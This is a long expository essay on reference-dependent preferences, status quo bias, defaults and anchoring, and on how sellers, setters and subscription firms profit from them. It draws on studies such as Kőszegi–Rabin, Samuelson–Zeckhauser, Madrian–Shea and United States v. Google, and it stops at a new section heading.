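# How defaults, expectations and anchors are used to exploit agents who judge by gains and losses or prefer the status quo

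## Status quo, default, reference point and anchor

Reference dependence is the tendency to judge an outcome partly by how it compares with a starting point, and not only by its own worth. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) gives the example of an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000. The money adds to her wealth, but she feels it as a loss. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mainly through prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. Central to the theory is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

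People also tend to keep their current arrangement, such as an insurance plan or a supplier, even when they would not have picked it in a fresh choice. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) calls this tendency status quo bias. Sellers, employers and negotiators often get to choose the starting point, so they can use both tendencies to change what a person will accept without changing the goods.

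### One phone contract, four starting points

A customer, Mara, has a phone plan of 20 gigabytes at $30 a month. Her term ends on 31 May, and early that month the operator sends her a letter that opens with an advertisement for a premium plan at $70. Further down, the operator tells her that her present plan will continue at $40 unless she replies. When she signed up, the shop assistant told her to expect a small rise, to about $35, and she has budgeted for $35 ever since.

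| Notion | Definition | For Mara | A change to this one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The state the agent is in before it chooses | 20 gigabytes at $30 | She is on an older tariff at $45 and gets the same letter |
| Default | The outcome that follows if the agent does nothing | The same plan at $40 | The plan lapses on 31 May unless she replies |
| Reference point | The outcome, or distribution of outcomes, against which the agent counts gains and losses | The plan at $35 | The shop assistant told her $50 |
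| Anchor | A number or offer seen first that pulls later judgements or counter-offers towards it | $70 | The letter opens with a basic plan at $15 |

Researchers have not always distinguished the status quo from the default. Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", which for Mara covers two different bills. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, built cases in which doing nothing brings change. In one, an investment manager will move Frank's money into another company's stock unless Frank objects. They also had 50 people choose between pairs of options, and varied separately which option was current and which would follow from inaction. When changing the result of inaction reversed someone's choice, 72% of the reversals favoured inaction. When changing the current state did so, 51%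 favoured the current state, which is close to chance (the figure was 62% when every option required some action). Dean (2022), in the lecture notes *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, mentions a later experiment that found both tendencies, so people probably do favour the status quo to some extent for its own sake. But much of what looks like a preference for the current state may be reluctance to act. *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), a review of research on why people avoid decisions, also treats the two as separate effects.

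The reference point is harder to observe than the status quo or the default because it depends on what the agent has in mind. Dean lists three possible reference points: what a person has, what she gets if she does nothing, and what she expects. In his example, a job offer will pay either $50,000 or $100,000. The lower salary could well feel like a loss, even though the applicant has never earned the higher one and would not get it by turning the job down.

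Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people measure gains and losses from what they expected rather than from the status quo. They point out that most experiments that seem to favour the status quo put people in situations where they expected to keep what they had, so both theories predict the same behaviour. Expectations can also explain why someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although the status quo is the same for both. But *Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, compared three possible reference points in a risky-choice experiment and found that people differed in which they used. The most common was the status quo payoff, followed by the earnings that the experimenter told participants to expect, and then by the average that their peers expected to earn. A seller who changes customers' expectations is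 therefore likely to move the reference points of only some of them.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point depends on what a person expected in the recent past. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it won't arrive still feels the loss, even though she has already corrected her beliefs. So the operator's letter sets Mara's default immediately, but her reference point stays near $35 for a time. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that how long "recent" lasts is a matter of judgement.

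Loss aversion is one of several explanations of status quo bias. A person can also favour the status quo without counting gains and losses. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013), for example, the chooser maximises an ordinary utility function, but what she already has restricts the alternatives she can choose from.

An anchor such as the $70 plan can shift Mara's estimates even though she does not own the plan, does not expect to buy it and will not get it by staying silent. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) found that people who start from a given number tend to adjust too little, even when the number comes from a wheel of fortune. After reading "$70", Mara may think $40 is a low price, or open her haggling at $38 instead of $30. If she saw $70 often enough to expect to pay it, the anchor would also become a reference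 point.

### The loss-aversion formula

Kőszegi and Rabin split satisfaction into two parts. Consumption utility, m, is what an outcome is worth apart from any comparison. Gain-loss utility, μ, comes from comparing the outcome c with the reference point r:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

In the simplest version μ is a line with a kink at zero:

μ(x) = ηx if x is zero or more, and μ(x) = ηλx if x is negative

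The weight η (eta) sets how much comparisons matter. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and is greater than 1 for a loss-averse agent. The agent makes the comparison separately for each good and for money, then adds up the results, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another.

Suppose η = 1, λ = 3, and Mara pays $40 a month for a plan that is worth $45 a month to her. Her consumption utility is 45 − 40 = 5. She counted on having the plan, so only the money counts as a gain or a loss. Measured from $35, the price is a loss of 5, which lowers her utility by 3 × 5 = 15, so her total is 5 − 15 = −10. Had the shop assistant told her $50, paying the same $40 for the same plan would be a gain of 10, and her total would be 5 + 10 = 15.

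She stays, though unhappily, because cancelling would be worse than her total of −10. If she cancels, she gains the $35 that she had set aside and loses a plan worth 45, which gives 35 − 3 × 45 = −100 from the same reference point.

When λ = 3, people choose as though losses count twice as much as gains, not three times as much, because their total utility also includes consumption utility. Gaining a dollar raises total utility by 1 + 1 = 2, and losing a dollar lowers it by 1 + 3 = 4.

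When the reference point is a distribution, the agent compares the outcome with each possibility and weights each comparison by its probability. Suppose someone expected a coin toss between $0 and $100 and receives $50. She has a gain of 50 relative to $0 and a loss of 50 relative to $100, each with weight one half. If losses count three times as much as gains, the result is 25 − 75 = −50, which cancels out the pleasure of the money. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that they know of no evidence on whether disappointment outweighs relief in such cases, so this feature of the model deserves less confidence than the kink.

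### When a default moves an agent without biases

A default can change what an agent does even if the agent has no gain-loss utility (η = 0), because switching may take time and effort. If moving to another operator would take an afternoon that Mara values at $60, she is right to stay for a year with an operator that charges up to $5 a month more than its rival. Searching for alternatives and thinking about them also take time and effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that it can be optimal to analyse a choice once and then stick with the result until circumstances change.

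A default can also be evidence that an option is good, because whoever chose it may have had better information. Even a person who has forgotten why she picked her present plan may reasonably presume that she had a reason. In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's hypothetical questions, about dividing a safety budget, participants had so little information that they could sensibly infer that the existing split was there for a reason. Participants still favoured the status quo in most of the other questions, where they had no basis for such an inference, so rational reasons cannot fully explain the preference.

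In bargaining, the most important case is when the default is the agent's outside option, meaning what it gets if it turns the offer down. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this case for public budgets. Only the "setter", such as a school board or highway department, may propose a budget, and it wants the largest one it can get. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect.

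Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 100 and she dislikes a shortfall as much as an excess of the same size. If the fallback is 40, she prefers a budget of 159 to it and is indifferent at 160, because 40 and 160 are both 60 away from her ideal. The setter can therefore get nearly 160, or exactly 160 if she votes yes when indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal assume. The maximum rises to 180 with a fallback of 20 and falls to 120 with a fallback of 80. If the fallback is 100 or higher, the setter cannot get a budget above the fallback.

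This voter has no loss aversion and no inertia. She picks the better of two budgets, but ends up with 60% more spending than she wants because nobody may put her preferred budget of 100 on the ballot. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, the worse the state of the old bridge, the more the highway department can get voters to spend on its replacement, although on a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the value of the old one.

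Their term for the fallback, "status quo", can mislead. In Oregon the fallback for many school districts was zero, while the schools were open and spending money. In the vocabulary of Mara's contract, zero was the default and the running school was the status quo. The state later came close to testing the effect of such a low default. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's nominal spending if voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

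The exact figure of 160 depends on the strong assumptions that the setter knows every voter's preferences, everyone votes, and there is a single vote with no second proposal. When voters differ, the deciding voter need not be the one with the middle ideal budget. Rosenthal later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The general finding that a worse fallback makes a captive voter accept a larger budget requires much weaker assumptions.

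### What counts as exploitation

A counterparty exploits a starting point when it gains by choosing one that leaves the agent worse off, by the agent's own standard, than another available policy would. The other policy may be the counterparty's, such as sending a renewal letter with a different default, or the agent's, such as a rule of refusing certain swaps. If a default saves customers an unnecessary form and saves the firm postage, the firm profits without exploiting them.

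Because the definition says "choosing", it excludes the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who only takes advantage of a fallback that the law sets. Romer and Rosenthal suspect that an agency wanting a larger budget would like a rule that makes the fallback low, and an agency that lobbied for such a rule would meet the definition. Mara's operator doesn't need to lobby, because it writes the offer and the default in the same letter.

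The agent may be a person, an electorate or software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or negotiating. It usually acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and it receives a seller's defaults, prices and first offers as part of the text or images it processes.

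"By its own standard" is ambiguous for a loss-averse agent, because the standard could be consumption utility alone or total utility, which also counts gains and losses. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a shopper who knows that a pair of shoes will be either free or half of what they are worth to her, with equal probability. If the shoes are worth $100 to her, she cannot credibly plan to refuse them at either price, so she always buys, and her consumption utility averages 75. But she also compares the price she pays with the price she might have paid. With η = 1, these gains and losses on money lower her expected total utility by 12.5 × (λ − 1). At λ = 3 her total is still 50. Above λ = 7 it is negative, and she would have been better off if the shop had never stocked the shoes. So a bargain in consumption terms can be a harm in total utility, though in this example only for someone far more loss-averse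 than Mara.

Harms also differ in severity. The most serious is a sure loss, in which the agent is certain to end up with something it ranks below what it could have kept. Suppose the operator offers to swap Mara's 20 gigabytes for a plan with less data and free calls abroad, and she accepts because she has no preference either way. Then it offers her 18 gigabytes at the same price, and she has no preference between that and the calls plan either. If she accepts again, she has given up 2 gigabytes for nothing. Such a series of trades is called a money pump, and here it works because the operator changes her status quo between offers.

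A missed gain is milder. The voter who approves a budget of 160 is no worse off than under the fallback of 40, and she could truthfully say that she preferred the proposal or was indifferent. She has lost what she would have gained from a budget of 100 instead of 160. The budget of 100 was feasible, but she never got to vote on it. Whether anyone has wronged her depends on whether she had a claim to that option, which the definition leaves open.

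In the remaining case, the price is above consumption value and the two standards give different answers. Mara's plan is worth $45 a month to her, but she has come to expect to have it at $35. With η = 1 and λ = 3, refusing to renew would give her a total of −100, so renewing is better for her at any price below $62.50. At that price she would pay $17.50 a month more than the plan is worth to her. Her decision to renew is correct given her reference point, so any complaint she has is about whatever led her to count on the plan.

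## Why people keep the default, and how firms profit from it

Mara's operator profits from its renewal letter only if she lets the plan renew. How far it can raise the price depends on why she stays. If she stays because leaving takes an afternoon, she will leave once the saving is worth that time, but she may go on paying for years if she never opens the letter.

### Evidence from students, staff and savers

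Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested for status quo bias by giving a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked them to invest an inheritance in one of four ways. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost next to nothing. Of those who started with cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who already held the bonds and 21% of those who held something else.

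They fitted a line to the pooled answers. If a share N of people would pick an option in a fresh choice, about 0.17 + 0.83N pick it when it is the status quo. An option that half would pick in a fresh choice gets 59% when it is the status quo, and one that only 39% would pick still narrowly beats a single rival. The line also implies that unpopular options gain the most, so being the current supplier may be worth most to a firm whose product is not very good. The students answered hypothetical questions for no money, but *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with samples of 311 and 316 people, found the bias again in three of the four scenarios it repeated, all except a choice of car colour.

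Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices by comparing long-standing members of a scheme with newcomers, who had no current plan to keep. In 1986 Harvard University offered its employees eight health plans. Among those aged 42 to 51, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the dominant plan of earlier years, covered 43% of people who had enrolled before 1980 but only 23% of new enrollees. In an ordinary year fewer than 4% of employees changed plans. Transfers would have had to be more than ten times as common for the earlier enrollees' choices to come close to the newcomers'. Some earlier enrollees may have stayed to keep a doctor, since Blue Cross let patients choose their physician. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same choice of physician appeared in 1985, about 5% of all employees moved to it from the standard one within a year.

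The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace pension funded from pay, unless they opted out. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that about 50% of new employees joined when they had to sign up and 86% when enrolment was the default. Many participants also kept the preset contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier hires had chosen. So the default brought more people into the plan, but it probably also reduced saving by some people who would otherwise have picked a higher rate.

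### How large default effects are, and how long they last

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations across all the datasets, and by an average of 27 percentage points in the 38 with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and significant in the opposite direction in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones.

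A gap between opt-in and opt-out does not show which default moves people away from what they would choose without one. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when not donating was the default. Nearly all of the gap between opt-in and opt-out therefore came from the opt-in form.

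Journals may publish studies that find an effect more readily than studies that find none, which would inflate any average of published results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution, though, because one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much.

Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Mertens and colleagues combined several hundred effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed those effects and found an average of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the correction lowered the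 average from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for these nudges was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if an average effect exists as if none does.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes the fair criticism that the correction assumes a symmetric bell curve of true effects. Few published results are negative, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative ones. The same data would also fit if most nudges worked weakly as intended and a few worked strongly. The blog also calculates that the positive effects in the critics' own model average 0.26, but this is weaker evidence, because the positive half of a bell curve has a positive average even when the curve is centred on zero.

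Both sides accept that effects differ greatly from one nudge to another, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular default. Nudges look weakest in environmental uses. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after correcting for publication bias. The case for large default effects in consumer markets rests mainly on field data, which show what people keep paying.

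Savings defaults also lose some of their effect over time. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 US retirement plans and a representative UK panel. Automatic enrolment had raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier work had found, but the average gain in saving was modest by 36 months. Workers who were not automatically enrolled could catch up by contributing more later.

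Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) accounted for job changes in *Smaller than We Thought?*. Employees often leave before the employer's matching contributions fully belong to them, and many withdraw their balances on leaving. Across nine US plans, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. The researchers found that automatic increases in the contribution rate added 0.3%, and that only 40% of employees with that default went through with the first increase. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research, explains that at firms that adopted both policies, the gap in saving rates between employees hired before and after the change shrank from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers used actual behaviour.

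These findings matter less to a firm selling subscriptions than to a government trying to increase people's retirement savings. The firm collects a payment every month until the customer cancels, so it can profit from a default even if the default's effect fades.

### What keeps people there

| Cause | Why the customer stays | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Changing takes time, money or thought | A saving larger than the cost |
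| Inattention | She does not notice that she has a choice | An event that forces a decision |
| Implied advice | She takes the default as a recommendation | Learning that the firm set it for its own benefit |
| Loss aversion | What she would give up weighs more than what she would get | A fresh choice in which she has neither option yet |

Any of these causes would lead her to keep the default, so researchers can't tell from her choice alone which one did. They look for situations that remove one cause and leave the others in place.

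Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move offices, with the new landlord covering moving costs and other expenses. Students whose firm was in an older building would pay a premium of about 10% of the newer building's rent to move there. Those whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of 22% to move to the older one. The second figure is more than twice the first, which is consistent with loss aversion, although other kinds of attachment to the current office could also contribute.

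In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel found that employees stayed in their health plans for reasons that had little to do with keeping a doctor. A large firm had replaced its plans and required every employee to choose a new one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, although premiums changed. The plans Handel compared gave access to the same doctors and differed only in what the employee paid. For some employees, one plan came to cost more than another whatever care they needed, yet most of those already in it stayed. New employees, who had no plan to keep, chose differently. Handel estimated average inertia at about $2,000, roughly the yearly saving an employee would pass up before switching.

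Handel's comparison separates inertia from taste, but his $2,000 figure combines paperwork, inattention and anything else that keeps people in place. An experiment can separate these causes by varying them one at a time. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. Further interventions suggested that employees kept the default mainly because of present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate inconvenience and so leads people to put off small tasks, and because of the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

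Estimates of switching costs also depend on how much the researcher assumes people lose by waiting. If a year outside a pension plan costs a worker thousands of dollars, only a very large switching cost could explain why she doesn't join. If she can make up the missed contributions later, she loses little by waiting, so a small switching cost is enough to explain the delay. Choukhmane gives this as the reason he estimates the cost of opting out at about $250, when previous studies had put it in the thousands.

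The evidence that people keep defaults because they see them as advice is less direct. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees took the preset fund as investment advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects in studies where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Those studies differed from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

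The reason people keep a default also affects how we judge the harm. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, show that the best default and the size of the welfare effects both depend on the model of why people keep it. Paying $20 extra can be worth it to avoid a chore, but a customer who pays it because she forgot gets nothing in return.

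### Low entry prices and higher renewals

A firm that expects customers to stay can attract them with a low price and raise it later. Suppose an insurance policy costs $100 a year to provide, and customers need it for two years. Half of them compare prices every year and switch freely, while the other half leave only if they save more than $30. In the second year, rivals offer new customers the policy at its $100 cost.

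An insurer that renews at $130 loses the customers who compare prices and earns $30 on each of the others. At $131 it would lose everyone. It would have to charge $100, and earn nothing, to keep the customers who compare. So it charges $130 and earns an average of $15 in the second year on each new customer.

If insurers compete hard for new customers, they give up that $15 in advance by charging $85 in the first year. Customers who compare pay $85 + $100 = $185 over the two years, and those who stay pay $85 + $130 = $215. The insurer breaks even. Those who stay pay $15 more than their cover costs to provide, which funds the discount for those who compare. Competition for new customers therefore does not protect those who stay. If competition were weaker, the insurer could keep some of the money as profit.

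The $30 limit applies only to a customer who looks at rival prices. If she renews without looking, the insurer can raise the price until she notices.

In *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing in the Medicare Part D Prescription Drug Insurance Exchange* (2014), Keith Ericson studied the US programme through which older people buy drug insurance from private firms. He found that from 2006 to 2010 insurers raised prices for existing enrollees while introducing cheaper plans. Older plans came to have premiums about 10% higher than comparable new ones.

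Getting customers to switch more often would not always make them better off as a group. In Handel's setting, more switching would have led healthier employees to leave the more generous plan, raising the premium for those who stayed. He estimated that the total loss from this sorting would double, even though individuals would be choosing better at the prices they faced.

### Subscriptions and replaced payment cards

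A subscription that renews automatically needs no decision from the customer, so a firm cannot easily tell a satisfied subscriber from one who has forgotten. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to separate the two. When a bank replaces a card, the old details may stop working, and the subscriber then has to enter new ones to continue. Cards expire or go missing for reasons that have little to do with how much the subscriber enjoys the service. If every subscriber had been attentive, cancellations should not rise much in the months when cards are replaced.

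Cancellations rose sharply when subscribers' payment cards were replaced. Using card records for ten popular services, Einav and colleagues estimated that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what sellers would earn if subscribers always decided actively. But replacing a card also reverses the default, so the subscription now ends unless the customer acts. Some people who still want the service may let it lapse because they put off typing in a card number, and counting them as formerly inattentive would overstate the effect.

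Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions rely on the same inattention, and obstacles to cancelling add a switching cost to it.

### What Google pays to be the default

Search engines are a rare case where a default has a market price. Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*. He ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through exclusive contracts of this kind.

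The payments show that Google expects the placement to be worth a great deal, but not why. Some users might choose another engine if asked, while others might be happy with any competent engine already in place. Google may also find it worth paying just to keep a rival from getting the position.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues separated these possibilities in a field experiment with desktop users. Requiring Google users to make an active choice raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep using it. When they changed the default from Google to Bing, many users did not change it back.

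Making people choose a search engine had little effect, which suggests that few use Google merely because switching is a chore. The other results suggest that people stay because of inattention and because of beliefs about Bing that they revise after using it. Much of what Google buys therefore seems to be protection against a rival becoming the default, since the rival would keep many of the users it received. The experiment covered desktop computers, so its figures may not apply to phones.

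In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts but declined to ban payments for default placement or to make Google sell Chrome. In December he limited default contracts to one year, which gives rivals a regular chance to bid. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026. Because the ruling allows payments, a rival has to outbid Google for default placement to get the exposure that changed users' minds in the experiment.

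### When keeping what one has is reasonable

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it is sometimes fully rational to prefer something because it is the status quo. He argues partly against the view behind a test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006).

The reversal test applies to someone who opposes changing a quantity in one direction. If she also opposes changing it in the other direction, she must think the current level is better than the levels on either side. This is unlikely to be true by chance, so she should be able to explain why it is true. If she can't, we have reason to suspect an irrational bias. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to people who oppose technologies that would raise human intelligence but would also oppose lowering it.

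Suppose Mara refuses both 25 gigabytes for $5 more a month and 15 gigabytes for $5 less. If she uses 19 gigabytes in a typical month, she has a good reason to refuse both. If she has no idea how much she uses, she may prefer 20 only because that is what the operator gave her. As Nebel points out, failing the test is evidence of irrational bias, but not proof.

Switching costs, the effort of deciding and uncertainty about the alternative are all legitimate reasons to keep the default. Critics of status quo bias usually reject other reasons, including money already spent, how long something has existed, and loss aversion.

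Nebel thinks this second list is too quick. Some theories hold that a person's reasons come only from her own preferences. They could call a preference irrational if she would lose it once she knew all the facts, but in many experiments people already know the relevant facts and still favour the status quo. The theorist could add a rule that an ideal chooser must ignore which option is current, but that rule assumes the conclusion that favouring the status quo is irrational. Nebel also defends a different theory, on which things of value that already exist can give us reason to keep them. His opening example is New Coke, a sweeter formula that did better in blind taste tests. Customers objected because the company was withdrawing the old drink, regardless of whether they liked the taste of the new one.

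His argument defends people who prefer what they have, so it does little to defend a subscriber who has forgotten that she subscribes and has formed no preference. It also does little to defend the employees Handel studied, who could have switched to a cheaper plan with the same doctors and given up little. It does apply to the Harvard employee who stayed with Blue Cross to keep a doctor she trusted. But an insurer can profit from her good reason for staying as easily as from another customer's forgetfulness. If keeping the doctor is worth $300 a year to her, the insurer can charge her up to $300 a year more than a rival would, and she will still be right to stay.

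## Expectations as the reference point, and who chooses among self-consistent plans

An insurer can charge a customer extra to keep her doctor. A shopper who doesn't yet own a product has no such tie to the seller, but she may still pay more than the product is worth to her if she has come to expect it. Mara would have renewed a phone plan worth $45 to her at up to $62.50 because a shop assistant had led her to expect it at $35. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person can also create such an expectation herself by planning what she will do.

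Suppose Mara is considering headphones that are worth $100 to her. If she plans to buy them, going home without them will feel like a loss, but if she plans not to, paying for them will. Either way, she has a reason to stick to her plan, so a seller who can influence the plan may be able to influence what she pays.

### Plans a buyer would carry out

Before she shops, Mara forms a plan. The plan and what she knows about prices give her a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and this becomes her reference point. At the till it is too late to change the reference point, so she takes whichever option gives her the highest total utility measured from it. Write F for the outcome (or distribution of outcomes) that she chooses and G for the one she expected:

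U(F | G) = the average of u(c | r) over the outcomes c in F and the reference outcomes r in G

Here u is consumption utility plus gain-loss utility, as before, and she counts gains and losses on the headphones separately from those on money.

A plan F is a personal equilibrium if she would carry it out once she expected to. No available alternative F′ may then be better:

U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F)

If she doesn't know what price she will find, her plan must include a choice for each possible price. Her reference point is the whole mix of possible outcomes under that plan, and she must be willing to carry out every part of it. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she correctly predicts both the prices and her own behaviour. They admit that this is an extreme form of the realistic assumption that people have some ability to predict what they will do.

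Several plans can pass this test. The preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest U(F | F), the total utility she expects in advance. Sarver (2024), in *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, describes personal equilibrium as a constraint that rules out the plans she would abandon, leaving her to choose the best of the rest.

### Why both plans work from $50 to $200

Let the headphones be worth v and cost p, with both known in advance.

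If Mara plans to buy, her reference point is having the headphones and having paid p. Buying brings no gain or loss, so her total is v − p. If she walks away, she gains the money she had expected to spend, worth ηp, and loses the headphones, which costs her ηλv. She carries out the plan if v − p ≥ ηp − ηλv, which gives

p ≤ v(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

If she plans not to buy, her reference point is no headphones and no payment. Staying away gives her 0. Buying gives her v − p, plus a gain of ηv on the headphones, minus a loss of ηλp on the money. She stays away if 0 ≥ v − p + ηv − ηλp, which gives

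p ≥ v(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

With v = 100, η = 1 and λ = 3, the upper limit is 100 × 4/2 = 200 and the lower limit is 100 × 2/4 = 50. At any price from $50 to $200, she buys if she expected to buy and stays away if she expected to stay away. With weaker loss aversion, at λ = 2, the range shrinks to between about $67 and $150.

She may also be unsure whether she will buy. If she expects to buy with probability q, buying beats walking away when 200 − 4p + 2q(p + 100) is positive. The table shows how high q has to be for that to hold.

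| Price | Total if she plans to buy and does | Total if she plans to stay away and does | Probability of buying at which she is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $150 | −50 | 0 | 80% |
| $190 | −90 | 0 | 97% |
| $200 | −100 | 0 | 100% |

Kőszegi and Rabin note that the in-between plans are unstable. At $150, a buyer who thinks the chance of buying is 85% will buy, and one who thinks it is 75% will not.

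So someone who could make Mara arrive certain that she will buy the headphones at $190 could sell them to her at that price. Her total would be −90, but buying would still be the right decision at the till, because walking away would give her 190 − 300 = −110. She would have done better never to expect the headphones. At such a high price, she has to be almost certain that she will buy, and she has to have expected to pay about that much.

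### Would a rational buyer ever plan to pay $190?

If Mara can choose her own plan, she has no reason to choose that one. When price and quality are certain, carrying out a plan brings no gains or losses, so she ranks plans by consumption utility alone. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the top-ranked plan is always self-consistent, because switching away from it would lower her consumption utility and bring losses that outweigh her gains. Her preferred personal equilibrium is therefore to buy below $100 and not buy above it, as she would if she were not loss-averse.

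This is a strong objection to the idea that a seller can exploit the whole range up to $200, but it rests on an assumption beyond self-consistency. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin say only that it "seems likely" that a person will choose the best plan she knows she will follow, since her expectations come from her own plans. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), they keep the assumption but also look for circumstances in which a more basic kind of rationality would justify it, without requiring people's first beliefs about the future to be correct.

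A buyer's first expectation may well come from someone else, such as a friend or salesperson who talked as though the purchase were settled before she had thought about not buying. She can still change her mind, but in the 2009 model doing so hurts, because people feel gains and losses when their beliefs about future consumption change. Suppose that on Monday Mara expects to buy the headphones for $150 on Saturday. If she drops the plan, she feels a gain of 150 and a loss of 300, a net of −150. This is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, because news about the future may count for less than the event itself. If she keeps the plan, her total on Saturday will be −50, so she is better off dropping it if the weight is below one third.

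Kőszegi and Rabin find it plausible that news about the distant future matters less, but they know of little evidence on how much less. If they are right, having time to think before the purchase protects the buyer. A seller would want her to start expecting the product early and to reconsider the purchase only at the till.

The seller gains nothing if the buyer first thinks about headphones when she sees them in the shop with a price tag. Kőszegi and Rabin say that her expectations should then start from that price. She can choose the better plan straight away, so the most she will pay is again $100.

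### Raising the price after she has decided

A seller can get around the objection by quoting a price at which buying really is her best plan and then raising it. Suppose Mara expects to pay a price pL below $100 and finds a higher price pH at the till. If she buys, her total is 100 − pH − 3(pH − pL). If she walks away, it is pL − 300. She buys as long as

pH ≤ 100 + pL/2

After a quote of $80, she will pay up to $140. Kőszegi and Rabin call the rise in what she will pay the attachment effect, because it comes from her unwillingness to lose something she expected to have. What they call the comparison effect works against it, because a lower quote makes the final price look worse. A quote of $40 therefore supports a final price of only $120. The seller does best with a quote just low enough to make her plan to buy. As the quote approaches $100, the highest price she will accept approaches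 $150. That is well short of $200, but she hasn't made any mistake in choosing her plan.

Kőszegi and Rabin use this logic to explain how some car dealers "throw a lowball", promising a very low price and trying to raise it once the customer is used to the idea of having the car. They add that the tactic can backfire if the final price looks too bad, and presume that dealers have learned which combinations work. They offer no sales data to show how well the tactic works.

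A deposit can strengthen the effect. Suppose Mara expects to pay $80 and has already paid $20 of that as a nonrefundable deposit. Walking away now saves her only $60, so the highest price she will accept rises from $140 to $150. Part of this rise has nothing to do with loss aversion. Even a buyer with no gain-loss utility would pay up to $120, because the $20 is gone either way. A refundable deposit doesn't change what either choice costs her, so in this model it can matter only by making her surer that she will buy. These figures come from the formula, and real customers may react quite differently.

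The price rise has to be a surprise, because a customer who knows that the dealer usually adds $60 will include it in her plan. Sarver points out that a shopper who expects that the store may raise its prices can also prefer to stay home, which commits her to not buying.

### Advertising that leaves her unsure what she will get

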